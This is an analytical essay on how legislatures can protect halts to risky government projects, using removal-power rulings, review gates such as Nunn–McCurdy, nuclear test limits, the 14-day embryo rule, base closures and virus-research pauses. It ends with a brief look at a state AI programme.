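In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no misconduct and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which had little choice because *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) concerned the same agency and the same removal clause. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) and overruled what was left of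 *Humphrey's Executor*.

Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, that officials who use it are the president's assistants, and that the president must be able to dismiss them in order to answer for what they do. He found that the FTC uses executive power when it makes rules with the force of law, when it investigates businesses and decides cases against them itself, and when it sues in federal court. He added that independent agencies are still subject to politics, because Congress gains influence over any body that the president cannot control.

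His argument about blame has some merit. When a commission makes a bad decision, voters may not know whom to punish, whereas they always know who the president is. But elections are a poor way to hold presidents accountable for harm that arrives late. A president in a second term will not face the voters again, and neither will one whose project causes an accident after the next inauguration.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by the other two dissenters, objected that nothing in the Constitution's text gives the president unlimited power to remove officials. Congress had protected commissioners since it created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887, and more than a dozen presidents had accepted this. She also argued that continuity and impartiality are constitutional values, and that elected politicians should decide how to balance them against the president's control.

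Sotomayor's practical objection, that other safeguards depend on protection from dismissal, matters more for the design of boards. The FTC's statute allows no party more than three of the five seats, but a president can now dismiss every member of the opposing party. Enough dismissals could reduce a commission to its chair. The FTC had two commissioners left on the day of the ruling. Sotomayor expected dozens of other bodies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to lose the same protection.

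Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried about its consequences. Congress had given these commissions wide powers partly because it thought no president would control them, and now the president controls them all. Congress could hand over such a power with a simple majority in each chamber, at most 218 votes in the House and 51 in the Senate, but could need 290 and 67 to take it back over a veto.

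### An exception built on the history of banking

The same day, the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) kept Lisa Cook in office as a Federal Reserve governor. In August 2025 a housing official had accused her of mortgage fraud, saying she had claimed two homes at once as her main residence before she joined the Fed. She has denied it, according to the Associated Press' *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can keep her job for now* (2026). Less than half an hour after the accusation appeared online, Trump posted that she must resign, and five days later he announced that he had fired her. No president had previously tried to dismiss a governor in the Fed's 111 years.

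As the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains, the Court held by five votes to four that the governors' protection is constitutional. It also held that the president must give a governor notice and a hearing before removing them. The hearing can be modest. Cook was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for responding. A social media post provided none of these.

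The majority rejected three government arguments that would have left the protection almost worthless: that courts could not review the president's reasons, that any concern about a governor's conduct or fitness was "cause" enough, and that a judge could not keep a governor in office while the case continued. The Court did not fully define "cause", but it said that judges should consider how serious the misconduct is, whether it is connected with the governor's duties, and whether the president simply wants a more agreeable replacement.

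The ruling on the third argument may be the most useful to a board with an urgent decision to make. Humphrey's estate won his unpaid salary, but Roosevelt had replaced him on the FTC long before. Cook, by contrast, could keep voting while she fought her dismissal.

Roberts based the exception on the history of central banking. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second in 1816, and gave the president little control over either. The president appointed only five of the Second Bank's 25 directors. Roberts also quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that mere suspicion of political control would damage a bank's credit. The economists' case for independence can extend to any field in which governments break their promises, but this historical argument applies to very little beyond monetary policy.

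The decision has limits even for the Fed. The government had asked for a stay that would have let Cook's dismissal take effect during the litigation, so the Court decided only that the government was unlikely to win on the arguments it had made. It did not decide whether Cook had done anything wrong or whether Trump may remove her for cause. He may try again after giving her a hearing, and she may then go back to court. Justices Samuel Alito and Amy Coney Barrett, who wrote two of the three dissenting opinions, objected to the Court saying so much so early in the case. Only Justice Clarence Thomas would have held the protection unconstitutional. The government had not asked for that, so the Court upheld the protection without hearing a party argue against it.

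Congress might try to protect another board by placing it inside the Fed. The majority in *Cook* anticipated this in a footnote. It upheld the Fed with its present structure and enforcement powers, but said it was not suggesting that Congress could add regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". The footnote does not prohibit adding such powers, but Congress could not rely on *Cook* to defend giving the Fed authority over laboratory safety.

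### A board that supervises only the government

Neither ruling concerned a board that only monitors a government-run project. Such a board would make no rules for companies, fine nobody and file no lawsuits. One can reasonably argue that it would exercise no executive power, and that Congress could therefore still protect its members from dismissal.

Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress "against private parties", and a government laboratory is not a private party. He also accepted that some offices carry no executive power, citing *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), in which the Court treated investigating and informing as possible ways to help Congress legislate. Congress may still create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". A board that inspected a laboratory and reported to Congress would fit that description well.

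Protection from dismissal is much harder to defend for board members who can stop the work. The Portland postmaster managed a government service and regulated nobody, and even Slaughter conceded that a president must be able to dismiss someone like him. By that logic, deciding whether a government laboratory runs its next experiment is closer to the centre of executive power than suing a company.

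*Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) supports the same conclusion. In 1985 Congress had instructed the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, to specify spending cuts that the president would then have to make. The Court held that the Comptroller General would be executing the law, even though the cuts applied to the government's own budget, and that he could not have that role because Congress could remove him. A finding that legally obliged a laboratory to stop would look very similar to his binding instructions on cuts.

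Historical precedent is unlikely to protect such a board as it protected the Fed. The closest early parallel is a board that Congress created in 1792 to inspect the annual testing of the government's coins. If the coins failed the standard, the responsible Mint officers would lose their posts. The dissenters in *Slaughter* cited this board as an early example of partial independence. Roberts replied that most of its members were cabinet officers whom the president could dismiss. The Chief Justice was also a member, and in Roberts's view the president could have removed him from the board, though not from the bench.

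A military project would raise a further difficulty, because the president commands the armed forces. Sotomayor accepted that, even under *Humphrey's Executor*, courts could strike down a law that stopped a president from carrying out constitutional duties in war or foreign affairs. A board that could halt a weapons programme might therefore have lost its protection even before 2026.

A board with the power to order a halt would probably count as executive, so the president could dismiss its members. A board that could only inspect and publish has a fair chance of keeping its protection, but even that is uncertain. Sotomayor listed the Chemical Safety Board among the agencies likely to come under the president's control, although it investigates industrial accidents and cannot fine anyone.

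### Substitutes for a protected board

Congress can plan for the possibility that a court strikes down board members' protection from dismissal. The Supreme Court usually removes only the unconstitutional protection and leaves the agency's powers intact. A safety board would then continue to certify experiments as safe, but the president could replace its members. The 1985 budget law addressed a similar problem with a fallback clause that required a vote in Congress on the spending cuts if a court struck down the Comptroller General's role. The Court struck down that role and let the fallback take effect. A law creating a safety board could likewise require the project to stop if members lost their protection, until Congress voted to resume it.

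The inspectors could also be placed in the legislature. The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress, not the president, can dismiss him, by impeachment or by a joint resolution for listed causes. But an auditor needs access to what he audits. In 2002 a federal judge threw out GAO's lawsuit for records of an energy task force led by Vice President Dick Cheney, and GAO did not appeal. On a secret project, the executive would also control security clearances.

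Advisory committees inside the executive usually have better access but weaker protection from dismissal. Since 1957, US law has required a committee of outside experts to review applications for nuclear reactor licences and make its reports public. This makes the advice harder to suppress, but it does not stop an administration from replacing the advisers. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the government on vaccines and appointed others. Giving each member the right to publish alone, as ARIA's outside experts on climate cooling can, would help only if members used that right before they were dismissed.

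Congress has also tried to make dismissals visible. The president must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, an official who investigates waste and abuse inside a department. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without doing so. In September a judge ruled that he had broken the law, but she declined to reinstate those who had sued because he could give notice and dismiss them again.

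A more promising option might be to protect a safety officer who ranks below the head of a department. In 1886 the Supreme Court allowed Congress to protect "inferior officers" whom a department head appoints, and *Slaughter* did not overrule that decision. Such an officer could order work to stop, but under a 2021 ruling on patent judges a superior would probably need the power to reverse the order. If the statute required the secretary to put any reversal in writing, Congress would at least learn who had restarted the work. Sotomayor doubted that this protection would last, because the majority's reasoning applies to anyone who exercises executive power, a point the government's lawyer had not denied. Ordinary civil servants are exposed too. Gorsuch noted that a 2026 regulation had moved tens of thousands of government posts into a category with less protection.

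Congress cannot reserve the decision to dismiss board members for one of its own committees. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto, which appeared in nearly 300 statutory provisions and let one or both chambers block executive action without the president's signature.

Congress still controls spending, which Gorsuch called its most notable remaining tool. An appropriation could forbid spending on a project's next stage until an inspection report had been public for 60 days. The president can frustrate Congress by withholding research money, but withholding money from a hazardous project helps to stop it. To continue the project, the president would have to spend money in violation of the appropriation, and officials who do that knowingly commit a crime.

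The condition has weaknesses, since federal prosecutors answer to the president and an administration may find other funds, as it did when it reportedly paid troops from research balances in 2025. Congress would also have to keep renewing an annual condition, although the president could not veto it without losing the rest of the bill. If the purpose is only to stop work, the condition may still be safer than a dismissal rule that a court can strike down.

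### Britain and the European Central Bank

British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so Parliament can give a board any protection it likes. A later Parliament, however, can remove that protection. The European Union protects its central bankers with a treaty that no single legislature can amend.

| Official | Who can dismiss | Grounds | What would change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
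| US Federal Trade Commissioner | The president | Any or none | A constitutional amendment or a new Supreme Court ruling |
| Federal Reserve governor | The president, after notice and a hearing | "Cause", which courts can review | An Act of Congress |
| Governor of the Bank of England | The Bank, with the Chancellor's consent | Long absence, bankruptcy, inability or unfitness | An Act of Parliament |
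| Head of Britain's National Audit Office | The monarch, at the request of both Houses | None listed | An Act of Parliament |
| Member of the European Central Bank's Executive Board | The EU's Court of Justice, at the bank's request | Serious misconduct, or no longer meeting the conditions of office | A treaty change that every member state ratifies |

British ministers do not always accept legal limits on their power to dismiss board members. A minister can remove ARIA's non-executive members on almost any ground the minister thinks appropriate. Where Parliament has imposed limits on ministers, a government can remove them quickly if it has the votes. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 required two thirds of all MPs to agree to an early election. On 28 October 2019 Boris Johnson failed to reach that number. The next day the Commons passed a short bill setting an election date, which needed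 only a simple majority, and it became law on 31 October.

A government can also bypass a protected body. The Office for Budget Responsibility produces Britain's official economic and budget forecasts, and a Chancellor cannot dismiss its leading members without the consent of a Commons committee. In September 2022 the Chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, left them in their jobs but announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without asking for their forecast. Government bond prices fell sharply within days, and he was out of office within a month. In 2024 Parliament gave the Office power to assess large tax and spending measures even if the Chancellor does not ask. Unlike Kwarteng's decision, bypassing a safety board might have no visible consequences until something went wrong.

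Of these bodies, the European Central Bank has the strongest protection against dismissal. Its Executive Board members serve non-renewable eight-year terms. The heads of national central banks, who vote with them on interest rates, can challenge a dismissal at the EU's Court of Justice. In 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption bureau suspended the governor of the country's central bank, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, on suspicion of bribery. The Court annulled the suspension in 2019 because Latvia had not supplied enough evidence of serious misconduct. Requiring such evidence protects central bankers from governments that invent charges, but in this case it put back in office a governor whom a Latvian court convicted of bribery in 2023.

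A treaty would protect a safety board from any one government's election, provided that other governments joined and none left. It would also make a badly designed board very hard to fix. Treaties also take time to come into force. In February 1992, governments signed the treaty that created the European Central Bank. Danish voters rejected it that June, and it took effect only in November 1993, after Denmark had won exemptions and voted again.

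## Review gates written into law

A legislature can also protect a halt in work without protecting anyone's job. Under a statutory review gate, work stays stopped until an official signs a required finding. A president may be able to replace an official who refuses, but someone must still sign the finding in their own name before work can resume.

A project's own milestone reviews give weaker protection, because its managers can drop them. For example, no statute requires ARIA's programme directors to hold their quarterly reviews.

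A sunset clause ends a law or power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. It therefore requires a vote but no finding. Renewal can become routine. Britain's law on military discipline expires unless Parliament passes a new Armed Forces Act every five years, and Parliament has always passed one. A sunset clause can also end a law or power that most legislators wanted to keep. In March 2020, three American surveillance powers expired because the House, the Senate and the president could not agree on the terms for renewing them.

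### The parts of a gate

Take the invented ministry that wanted to skip a year of safety tests before an election. Its parliament might have passed this law in advance:

*From 1 March, nobody may spend public money on the demonstration unless the chief safety inspector certifies that the machine has passed its tests. In wartime the prime minister may waive this rule by giving parliament written reasons. Anyone who spends money without a certificate or a waiver commits an offence.*

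The date set in the law triggers the review, and the inspector determines whether the tests have been passed. Without a finding that they were passed, the demonstration does not go ahead unless the prime minister grants a waiver. Breaking this rule is a criminal offence.

A small change to any of these parts could make the law useless. If the trigger were "full operation" instead of a date, the ministry could call its demonstration a trial. If the inspector had to certify only that the project was "in the national interest", he or she could sign without looking at the test results. If the project's own director were the certifier, he or she would probably sign whatever the wording. If the default let work continue unless the inspector objected within 30 days, the ministry would benefit from keeping the inspector short of staff. If a waiver needed no reasons, the prime minister would risk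 nothing by granting one, and if there were no sanction, officials could go ahead without certification.

### Nunn–McCurdy and the cost of weapons

In the early 1980s the costs of the Black Hawk helicopter and the Patriot missile rose far above their estimates. Congress responded in 1982 with a rule, named after Senator Sam Nunn and Representative David McCurdy, that required the Pentagon to tell Congress when a major weapons programme went over its estimated cost. Senator John Tower had compared an earlier version to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks", but McCurdy expected the embarrassment of reporting an overrun to make senior officials ask whether the weapon was still worth buying.

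The trigger is growth in the cost per unit, which is usually the total cost of development, procurement and construction divided by the number of units. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, a breach is "significant" when this cost rises 15% above the current estimate or 30% above the original one, and "critical" when it rises 25% above the current estimate or 50% above the original.

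For the 2006 fiscal year, Congress added a comparison with the original estimate to the test, because the Pentagon could avoid a breach by adopting a new estimate. Suppose a missile starts at $100 million, the Pentagon revises the estimate to $124 million, and the cost then reaches $154 million. Each rise is below 25% of the estimate in force at the time, so neither is critical under the old test. But the missile now costs 54% more than the Pentagon first estimated, which is a critical breach under the new test.

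In 2009 Congress changed the default. Under section 4376 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, the defence secretary must now terminate a programme after a critical breach unless he sends Congress a certificate within 60 days of the date when the breach report is due. He has to certify five things:

1. The programme is essential to national security.
2. No cheaper alternative would do the job acceptably.
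3. The Pentagon's director of cost assessment has found the new estimate reasonable.
4. The programme matters more than the ones that will lose money to pay for it.
5. Its managers can control its costs.

The secretary makes four of these five judgements himself, and the cost director, who works for him, makes the other. A certified programme normally loses its latest milestone approval. It must restructure and win a new approval before it signs more contracts, with some exceptions.

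The law also bars the Pentagon from committing money to the programme's major contracts if it fails to send Congress the required report or certificate. Under another section of the U.S. Code, this restriction ends after Congress has had the documents for 30 days of continuous session. Congress does not have to approve them. It can pass a law against the programme during the 30 days, but it could do so without this provision.

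Few programmes have ended this way. The Congressional Research Service counts 37 breaches from 2007 to 2015, 24 of them critical. It names three programmes that the Pentagon cancelled after critical breaches in those years: two helicopters and a family of radios. A fourth, a naval missile defence system, ended in 2001. Some programmes breached twice, so the watchdog group POGO miscounts when it treats the 37 breaches as 37 programmes and reports that the Pentagon terminated only four of them.

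GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011) reports that 18 of the 47 programmes that had breached did so more than once, so costs often remained out of control after a first breach. Breaches have since become rarer, averaging 2.4 a year over the ten years from 2012, compared with about 5.7 a year over the 13 years from 1997, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025). Few analysts credit the Act itself for the decline.

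The number of cancellations may understate the Act's influence, because a breach can weaken a programme that is later cancelled for other stated reasons. The Marine Corps' Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle breached in 2010, and Defence Secretary Robert Gates cancelled it in January 2011 as too expensive.

The trigger is a poor measure of trouble. The Pentagon once cut its order for a small guided bomb from 24,000 to 12,600 because it needed fewer. The price of each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000, but the fixed development costs were spread over about half as many bombs, so the official unit cost rose by 17% and the programme breached the threshold. Managers can also change their plans to avoid a breach. The manager of the Marine Corps' AH-1Z attack helicopter reportedly said the programme had cut its planned purchase from 105 to 58 "to avoid a critical Nunn-McCurdy breach". The rule covers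 only the largest programmes, and it exempts highly sensitive classified ones.

The warning often comes late, too. GAO found that nearly 40% of breaches came after the Pentagon had decided to start production, when it had fewer ways to restructure the program. About 255 days can also pass between when a manager first has good reason to suspect a breach and when the secretary certifies the program.

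### The Sentinel missile passes the gate

Northrop Grumman is developing Sentinel, a nuclear missile, to replace the Minuteman III missiles that the Air Force has kept in silos for over fifty years. The project includes replacing more than 600 facilities in five states, according to Military Times (2026). On 18 January 2024 the Air Force told Congress that Sentinel was in critical cost breach. The Department of Defense later estimated the total cost at $140.9 billion, 81% more than the September 2020 estimate. Most of the increase came from silos and launch centres, not the missile.

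William LaPlante, the under secretary in charge of buying weapons, certified on 8 July that Sentinel met all five conditions. The defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, had delegated the decision to him, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sentinel ICBM Survives Pentagon Review, But Cost Jumps 81%*. LaPlante also approved Sentinel's passage from one milestone to the next. The Pentagon had not published a report on its six-month review when Arms Control Today's *Overbudget ICBM Program Survives Review* (2024) appeared.

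After the review, LaPlante withdrew approval for full engineering development and ordered the Air Force to restructure the programme. In spring 2025 the Air Force gave up its plan to reuse the old silos. It now intends to dig 450 new ones, and Hadley (2026) reports in *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* that just over a quarter could be on land the Air Force does not yet own.

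But the Air Force and its contractors continued the critical technical work on Sentinel throughout the restructuring, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Delivering deterrence* (2026). The Air Force planned a new milestone decision by the end of 2026. That decision will also set a new cost estimate for Sentinel, because a critical breach lets the Pentagon replace even the original one. If the new estimate is near $141 billion for the same number of missiles, the cost could grow by another $35 billion before the next critical breach.

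Congress might have reached the same decision, since most of its members support land-based nuclear missiles. But the certificate provides almost no evidence either way, because officials responsible for nuclear deterrence were never likely to find a nuclear missile inessential to national security.

### A fixed allowance of nuclear tests

In 1992 Congress rejected a gate for nuclear tests that resembled Nunn–McCurdy and adopted a much stricter one. The Senate Appropriations Committee had proposed to stop testing unless the president certified that a test for weapon safety was in the national interest. Senator Bennett Johnston defended that version, arguing that most American warheads lacked modern safety features, and put descriptions of 32 past nuclear weapons accidents into the record.

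Senators Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell proposed a fixed allowance of nuclear tests instead. The text in the Congressional Record barred all tests before 1 July 1993. After that, the president could test only after sending Congress an annual report on the tests needed to make particular warheads safer and waiting 90 days, during which Congress could pass a resolution to block the tests. He could hold no more than five tests in each reporting period and 15 altogether. A British test in Nevada counted towards the limit. The text barred public funding for any other test and banned all tests from 30 September 1996.

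The committee's version would have let a president order as many tests as he was willing to certify, but the senators' version capped the number of tests no matter how vital he thought they were.

The final law added an exception that lifted the ban if a foreign state tested after 30 September 1996. President George H. W. Bush disliked the limits, but they were part of a bill that also funded the Super Collider in Texas. He signed it on 2 October 1992, a month before a presidential election, so electoral pressure helped put the halt into law.

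Early the next year, nobody in the new Clinton administration was arguing for a longer moratorium, according to *The CTBT and the Origin of the Moratorium*, a memoir by a senior arms control official (Graham, 2021). Every national security agency wanted to use the 15 tests. But Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary, questioned the directors of the weapons laboratories and came to doubt that the tests were worth holding. Clinton extended the moratorium in July 1993 and kept it in place after China tested that October. The United States never used any of its 15 tests.

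The law did not require that restraint, but it probably made it easier, because supporters of testing had to justify a short series of experiments that would end within three years anyway. A laboratory with no such deadline could have argued that each test would lead to the next.

In 1996, before the permanent ban took effect, Senators Jon Kyl and Harry Reid proposed an amendment to let testing continue. The administration replied, in a letter printed in the Congressional Record, that the amendment risked "delaying or derailing" talks on a worldwide test ban treaty. The amendment failed, and the ban took effect on schedule.

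The American ban lasted less than two years. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, which satisfied the exception, and the ban lapsed without a vote or a finding. The Senate rejected the test ban treaty in 1999, but the United States still did not resume testing. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) records that each president since has said the country would continue its moratorium, so for more than 25 years the halt depended on presidential policy.

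There were other reasons not to test. The laboratories developed computer models and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. The United States had also tested more than any other country, so it stood to lose the most if all countries resumed testing. Preparing a test would take two to three years, more because of safety and environmental rules than equipment. A president could waive those rules by declaring a national emergency.

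Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, credits the 1992 law with prompting other countries to stop testing (*Statement from Ernest J. Moniz on the 30th Anniversary*, 2022). The law may have influenced some of them, but Russia and France had announced moratoria before Congress acted, and France and China both tested afterward.

In October 2025 President Trump said he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, though his energy secretary said days later that the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosions. That December Congress moved the ban on underground tests to another part of the statute book and kept the wording of its exception, which lifts the ban if a foreign state tests after September 1996 (U.S. Code, *Testing of nuclear weapons*, 2025). Because foreign states have tested since then, the re-enacted ban probably forbids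 nothing.

### Putting technical judgement on record

After nuclear testing stopped, presidents needed another way to know whether the weapons still worked. Clinton asked for an annual assessment in 1995, and Congress made it a legal requirement in 2002. The directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories and the commander of the nuclear forces must each assess the safety, reliability and performance of the weapons. The laboratory directors must also say whether any problem requires a nuclear test.

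The law requires the defence and energy secretaries to pass these reports to the president unchanged. They may add comments, including objections to a director's conclusion. The president must then forward the reports to Congress.

Before the *Challenger* launch, managers withdrew their engineers' advice against launching, and the senior officials who approved the launch never heard of the objection. NASA had no rule requiring the engineers' written opinion to reach those officials unchanged. With such a rule, the managers could still have recommended a launch, but they could not have hidden the disagreement.

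The annual assessment has no default and no sanction, so it does not by itself start or stop a test. It does make it harder for a president to give a false technical reason for testing, because the president would have to explain why the laboratory directors had written that the weapons did not need it. It would do little to restrain a president who gave a political reason, such as a wish to impress Russia. Much of the assessment is also secret, so members of Congress can read it but cannot easily use it in a public argument. The directors are not neutral either, because their laboratories depend on the budget for maintaining the weapons.

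### Fourteen days for a human embryo

In 1984 a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that Britain allow research on human embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation. The primitive streak, a line of cells that marks where the body will form, appears at about that point. Parliament adopted the limit in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990.

The Act lets a regulator decide which projects to approve but sets a fixed limit on all of them. Nobody may do research on a human embryo without a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which must be satisfied that the project serves one of the purposes listed in the law and needs embryos. Its inspectors visit the laboratories, and it can revoke a licence. But no licence can permit anyone to keep an embryo once the primitive streak has appeared, or beyond 14 days, not counting time in a freezer.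 A scientist who breaks that rule faces up to ten years in prison.

The health secretary appoints the members of the UK's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, so a government could pick people who favoured research. Those members could approve more projects, but they could not allow research on an embryo beyond the 14-day limit set by law.

For about 25 years the limit did not restrict scientists, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in a dish for that long. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York reported growing embryos for 12 or 13 days. They stopped because of the rule, which the American team followed as an international norm. Many researchers now want a longer limit so they can study the weeks when many pregnancies fail. In November 2024 the Authority decided to recommend a 28-day limit, but only Parliament can change the law.

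Scientists can now assemble stem cells into structures that closely resemble early embryos. The Act does not cover these structures, which legislators could not have foreseen. British researchers drew up a voluntary code for this work in 2024. A precise limit is easy to enforce against the technique it was written for, but it may not apply to later ones.

### Base closures that took effect unless Congress objected

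Members of Congress rarely want a military base in their district to close. A 1977 law gave them ways to delay closures, and the Pentagon closed no major base for the next decade. Congress then passed laws to stop itself from interfering, first in 1988 and in fuller form in 1990.

The 1990 procedure required the defence secretary to draw up a list of bases to close, using published criteria. An independent commission held hearings and could change the list. The president then had to accept or reject the whole list, and could send it back for revision once. If he accepted it, the bases closed unless Congress passed a resolution within 45 days rejecting the entire list. The president, having just approved the list, could veto that resolution, so opponents realistically needed two thirds of both chambers to block the closures.

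Suppose a list closes bases in 30 of the 435 House districts. If the House voted on each base separately, those 30 members could trade votes with colleagues who feared for their own bases next time. A single vote on the whole list prevents these trades, and the other 405 members can support it because their districts lose no bases.

The four rounds between 1988 and 1995 closed 97 major bases, and a fifth round followed in 2005. Congress never rejected a list. The House voted against doing so by 364 to 60 in 1991 and by 324 to 85 in 2005.

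In 1995 the commission decided to close large Air Force repair depots in California and Texas, two states with many electoral votes, a year before the presidential election. President Clinton accepted the list but still softened the decision by promising to keep thousands of the jobs, with private contractors taking over the work at the same sites. Republicans accused him of playing politics with the process, and Congress refused to authorise another round until 2001. It has authorised none since the 2005 round, although the Pentagon repeatedly asked for one in the 2010s.

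The commissions therefore gave strong protection to each decision to close a base, but they could not protect the procedure itself, because every new round needed a new law. The problem also suited them unusually well, because the losses fell on a few districts, the savings went to everyone, and most members of Congress agreed that the country had too many bases.

### A pause on virus research without a law

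In 2014 the US government paused some dangerous research without a statute. That summer several federal laboratories had accidents. One exposed its staff to anthrax, and another found forgotten vials of smallpox. On 17 October the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease in mammals. It also asked scientists already funded for such work to stop voluntarily.

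The pause began the same day, much faster than Congress could have acted. It also covered research that few people thought dangerous, such as developing mice that could catch MERS, which scientists needed to test treatments. Agency heads could exempt projects that were urgent for public health or national security, and NIH eventually let about half of the 21 affected projects continue.

NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, after the health department adopted a new review procedure. Before NIH funded a proposal likely to create a more dangerous version of a possible pandemic virus, a government panel would review it. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects in its first few years, because the criteria for referral were narrow and the agency that wanted to fund the work decided which proposals to send.

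In May 2024 the Biden White House published a broader policy. On 5 May 2025, the day before it took effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace it. His order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready and gave the White House science office 120 days to write one. NIH suspended dozens of studies that summer. The science office missed its September deadline, and at the start of 2026 laboratories were still waiting for the policy, which was supposed to specify which experiments they could resume.

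The executive branch made all of these changes. An administration could start a pause in a day, and that administration or the next could widen or end it without asking Congress. Senator Rand Paul has proposed a law that would require agencies to get an independent board's approval before funding high-risk research. A Senate committee approved his bill in 2024, but the full Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

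### When a certificate becomes paperwork

All of these rules stop work by default. Some bind and others hardly matter, depending on who can let the work continue and what they must do first.

| Rule | Who can let the work continue | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Nunn–McCurdy | The defence secretary or a delegate | A signed certificate |
| Nuclear tests, 1993–96 | The president, up to 15 times | A report to Congress and a 90-day wait |
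| 14-day embryo limit | Parliament | A new Act |
| Base closure list | Congress | A vote to reject the whole list, probably over a veto |
| Virus research pause | The White House or an agency head | A new policy or an exemption |

A certificate is useful only if the official would have refused to sign it for a bad project. Suppose 200 projects reach a gate and half of them are sound. An official who approves all the sound projects and 95 of the unsound ones signs 195 certificates, of which 51% are for sound projects, barely better than picking at random. A stricter official who approves 90 of the sound projects and 20 of the unsound ones signs 110 certificates, of which 82% are for sound projects, but also rejects ten sound projects.

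Officials are more likely to refuse to continue a project if they have no personal stake in its success. LaPlante was responsible for both buying Sentinel and deciding whether to keep it, whereas the members of a base closure commission went back to their careers once they had finished the list.

Review gates also need a definite test. It is easy to check whether 14 days have passed, and a false answer could send a scientist to prison. But nobody can prove that a weapon is inessential to national security, and Nunn–McCurdy sets no penalty for certifying one as essential too readily. A definite test may still measure the wrong thing, as the guided bomb's unit cost did, or miss something new, like the embryo models. A legislature can reduce this problem by requiring both a fixed limit and an expert's judgement, as the 1990 embryo law does.

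The MERS mice are a good reason for a gate to have a waiver, since a pause that blocks obviously useful work loses supporters and invites repeal. The 1992 test law is a better model for the waiver than an open-ended certificate. It limited the number of exceptions in advance and gave Congress time to object to each year's programme, so a president could not have justified every test as an emergency.

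Blocking funds is the most practical sanction for a government project, because officials cannot easily run a laboratory without money. But the funds have to stay blocked until someone makes the required finding. Under Nunn–McCurdy, they are released once the documents have been with Congress for a set period, whatever the documents contain.

### A legislature can always amend its own law

Any legislature that creates a gate can remove it, so a gate may restrain only politicians who had little desire to get past it. The example of Britain's fixed-term parliament law, which MPs easily got round in 2019, supports this criticism.

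Existing law has a larger advantage in the United States. A repeal normally needs the House, 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, so supporters of a halt can preserve it by blocking repeal at any one of these steps. If a project needs new funding approved each year, the same rules favour those who want to block the money. A gate therefore matters most after a small shift in opinion. The House, the Senate and the president can still repeal it if all three want it gone.

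Legislators can also hide the repeal in a larger bill. Congress passed the 1992 limits on nuclear tests as one section of an annual spending bill that the president did not want to veto, and a later Congress could have repealed them the same way.

British law has no such arithmetic, yet the 14-day rule has outlasted governments with very large majorities. In 2001 and 2008 Parliament widened the purposes and kinds of embryo research it allowed, but kept the limit both times. The parties usually let MPs vote on embryo research according to their consciences, so ministers could not count on their majority. Until 2016 they also had no strong reason to try to change the limit. The rule has been properly tested only since then, because keeping it now means giving up research that scientists know how to do.

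LaPlante could certify Sentinel to continue on his own authority, after a review that the public could not read. But members of Congress would have had to vote to abolish the Nunn–McCurdy rule or exempt Sentinel from it, and their opponents could have used that vote against them. The need for a vote is a modest obstacle for a popular weapon but a larger one for a project that voters already fear, provided that they learn of the vote before election day.

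## Testing the devices on a pause decision in a state AI project

By December 2026 no government had announced its own project to train frontier AI, so none had faced a decision to pause one. The closest American programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to it and companies another $2.5 billion, partly in computing power and access to their models, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) puts the first year's portfolio at 297 projects. Genesis depends on the supercomputers of large technology companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official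 Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). Pausing Genesis would interrupt many scientific studies but leave the most capable models with the companies that train them.

So far Genesis has depended on short-term funding, the usual problem of long research programmes. Its director, Darío Gil, calls it a "decade-long endeavor", but in late November it was running on stopgap money that would expire on 11 December. Both chambers of Congress had rejected a $1.2 billion request for the department's AI and quantum office.

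Some other governments pay to train AI models. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute makes the Falcon models, and Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology released Apertus in 2025. These models are well behind the leading companies' systems.

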